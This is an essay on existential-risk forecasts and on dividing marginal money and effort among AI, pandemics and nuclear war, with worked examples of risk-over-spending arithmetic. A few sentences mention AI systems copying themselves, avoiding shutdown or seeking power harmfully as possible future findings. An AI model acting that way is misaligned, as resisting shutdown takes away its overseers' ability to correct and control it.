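Participants disagreed far more than the medians show. The median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 7.5% among the third of participants most worried about AI and 0.01% among the least worried third, a 750-fold difference. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

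In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. The groups read background material, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

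Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides understood each other's arguments fairly well, so ignorance of the other side's case was probably not the cause. Both also expected AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people at everything relevant;
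- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond.

The third question is whether the difficulty humans would have in causing extinction also applies to machines. The sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, while the worried group thought several mechanisms were plausible. New lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully were among the developments before 2030 that would most change the sceptics' minds. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence about lethal technology might persuade the sceptics without changing the worried group's views much.

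Few near-term events would do much to narrow the participants' disagreement. One of the most promising was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by only about 1.2 points.

The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30%, and the worried group 40%, for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about when things would go wrong. Several sceptics also found their own low figures alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

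In the original tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biology and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. We would expect this if people disagree about how hard it is to kill everyone by any means, although some people may just be more pessimistic than others. Either way, those who rate the other dangers highly don't usually treat them as a reason to rate AI low.

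### How far to trust the numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly, so we can't use their record so far to decide whose long-range estimates to believe.

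Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is some reason to think the tournament's AI forecasts were too low, at least for the next few decades, because superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. The Olympiad result is not evidence either way on whether such an AI could reach the last survivors.

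Risk estimates also depend on how people express small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Forecasters are more used to probabilities and might shift much less, but nobody tested this in the tournament. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* concludes that none of the available aggregate forecasts looks reliable.

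That seems right about the absolute levels of risk. The ratios between risks may be a little more reliable, because a habit of overestimating every small probability would raise both estimates. But when both estimates are guesses this rough, a factor of three between them is only weak evidence that one risk is larger.

### From the size of a risk to the next unit of effort

The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers' time among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 extra researchers. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. In the closing survey, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that $50 billion to nuclear war and the second largest to AI.

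Those answers can be consistent. The institute suggests that superforecasters thought nuclear war deserved more money in total but that AI was underfunded at the time. They answered in 2022, and attention to AI risk has grown a great deal since.

80,000 Hours' method multiplies scale, tractability (which it calls solvability) and neglectedness. Written out in that order, the three factors have units that cancel:

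(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra money) = good done ÷ extra money.

An extra million is a large percentage increase for a field that has ten million, and hardly noticeable for one that has ten billion.

Suppose that AI poses a 3% risk and already gets 10 units of spending, while pandemics pose a 2% risk and get 1 unit. Suppose also that the two are equally tractable, and that returns diminish so that each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of a risk. The value of the next unit is then proportional to risk divided by spending:

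- AI: 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3
- Pandemics: 2 ÷ 1 = 2

Although AI is the larger risk, the next unit would do nearly seven times as much good if spent on pandemics rather than AI. New money should keep going to pandemics until they have about 6.7 units. But if we could reallocate all 11 units from scratch, AI would get 6.6 and pandemics 4.4, in proportion to the risks.

In this example, it hardly matters whether extinction is easy. The next unit of effort would still go to pandemics if the pandemic risk doubled to 4%. It would also go there if the risk fell to 0.4%, because it would be worth 0.4 there and 0.3 elsewhere. The decision would change only if the pandemic risk fell below 0.3%.

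By the same arithmetic, and assuming equal tractability, Ord's figures imply that the next unit of spending should go to pandemics once AI safety gets more than about 3 times as much as they do. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is 38 times. For nuclear war, the thresholds are 100 times on Ord's figures and about 5 times on the superforecasters'. On Cotra's estimates, AI safety would need to get between 7 and 30 times as much as biosecurity before the next unit should go to biosecurity. Her suggestion that some people move to biosecurity makes sense if the gap in effort is that large or if the remaining work there is unusually tractable.

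To compare real budgets with these thresholds, we have to decide which spending to count. Governments pay for hospitals, vaccines and disease surveillance for reasons unrelated to extinction, and only part of that spending would help against a pathogen that threatened everyone. AI companies do safety work that also makes their products more useful. Pandemic prevention could look well funded or neglected, depending on how broadly we count. The change in funding is clearer for nuclear war, where Ord reports that funding to reduce the danger collapsed while the danger grew.

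The risk might also become harder to reduce as extinction gets easier to cause, because when there are very many possible attackers, stopping half of them barely lowers the risk. Defences that protect people whoever the attacker is, such as cleaner indoor air, would keep more of their value.

Timing also affects where the next effort should go. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050. Those forecasts came before the surprises in AI progress, so AI may overtake nuclear war sooner. Effort has to come before the danger does, and some kinds of work take many years to produce results. A nearer danger can therefore deserve the next unit of effort even if a later one is larger, provided there will still be time to act on the later one.

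### Should most longtermists work on AI?

Simeon Campos argued in 2022 that longtermists who want to maximise their impact, including most of those with a background in biology, should strongly consider working on AI. He thought superintelligent AI could kill everyone or greatly speed up the growth of whatever people value, so it matters both for survival and for how good the future is. He was more than 75% confident in this, and thought the size of the biological risk was the main thing that could prove him wrong.

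Campos thought Ord had greatly overestimated that risk, because about 1,000 survivors might be enough for humanity to recover, and sequencing genetic material in the environment might soon reveal a disease that spreads without symptoms. He said he would probably be wrong if recovery required more than 1% of the world's population to survive, or if a smaller disaster was very likely to cause a permanent collapse.

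Campos thinks it is very hard for humans to cause extinction, and he ranks AI higher partly for that reason. He therefore holds the view attributed to people who put AI first in the argument against AI safety.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that Campos had gone too far in saying there was "no other literal X-risk", and that somebody well suited to nuclear policy might reduce existential risk more by staying in it than by moving to AI. Campos replied that if his critics wrote out a story of how nuclear war or a bioweapon could kill everyone, and multiplied the probabilities of each step, they would get a very low probability.

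That challenge has two problems besides the usual dangers of multiplying probabilities across stages. It favours simple disasters over complicated ones, as another reader pointed out, and people who know a plausible biological story have good reason not to publish it. One participant in the tournament declined to forecast extinction from biology by 2045, but said the probability was substantially higher than 1 in 10,000. The lack of detailed public scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than Campos suggests, though secrecy is not evidence that the scenarios are good.

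Another reader asked about disasters that leave survivors but stop humanity from ever reaching the stars. Campos answered that if a collapse had a 10% chance of doing that, the chance of a biological collapse this century would have to exceed 5% to change his conclusion that 95% of longtermists should work on AI. At 5%, the chance that such a collapse happens and permanently keeps humanity from the stars is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, a twentieth of a 10% risk from AI.

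He described this as assuming linear returns, at least for the first few thousand people, but with linear returns everyone should work on the larger risk. A 95-to-5 split fits the diminishing returns in the example above. The split also depends on accepting Ord's 10% for AI while rejecting his 3.3% for engineered pandemics. With both of Ord's figures, the same rule would assign a quarter of the people to pandemics. And since the rule divides the whole workforce, the next person can't use it to choose between the risks without knowing how many people already work on each.

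### Do short timelines make other work useless?

A stronger claim is that if advanced AI is coming soon, even otherwise valuable work on other problems is nearly worthless. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum examined three arguments for this claim and rejected all of them as general rules.

The first is that a well-behaved superintelligence will solve the other problems for us. According to the analysis, many of these problems need more than intelligence. An AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to build factories, pass laws and persuade the public to take it. Some work on these problems also helps before superintelligence arrives, which matters a great deal if it prevents a deadly pandemic in the meantime.

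The second argument, that a misaligned AI will destroy everything anyway, does not make other work pointless. If the chance of that is 10%, other work keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases. People likewise still see a point in other work despite the danger of nuclear war.

According to the third, AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their resources and wait. But the same uncertainty would undermine much of today's AI safety work. And if a field stops hiring while it waits, it loses experts who might be badly needed during the transition.

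AI may make some work more valuable. In the comments, one of the analysts cited controls on the materials for biological weapons. These might be only a fairly good investment while attackers lack the knowledge to use the materials, but a much better one once AI supplies that knowledge.

Critics thought the analysis had argued against a claim that was too easy to refute. One pointed out that the main reason to prioritise AI is its importance, which could outweigh other work even if that work is still useful. Another suggested a more moderate claim, that advanced AI reduces the expected value of other work by perhaps 50–90%, which could still justify moving a lot of money.

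Both criticisms are fair, but even the moderate claim doesn't settle where the next unit of effort should go. In the example with risks of 3% and 2%, a 70% cut would lower the value of the next unit for pandemics from 2 to 0.6, which is still twice the value for AI. A 90% cut would lower it to 0.2, less than the value for AI. The two values are equal at a cut of 85%, so the better choice depends on how much of its value a particular project would lose and how crowded the two fields are.
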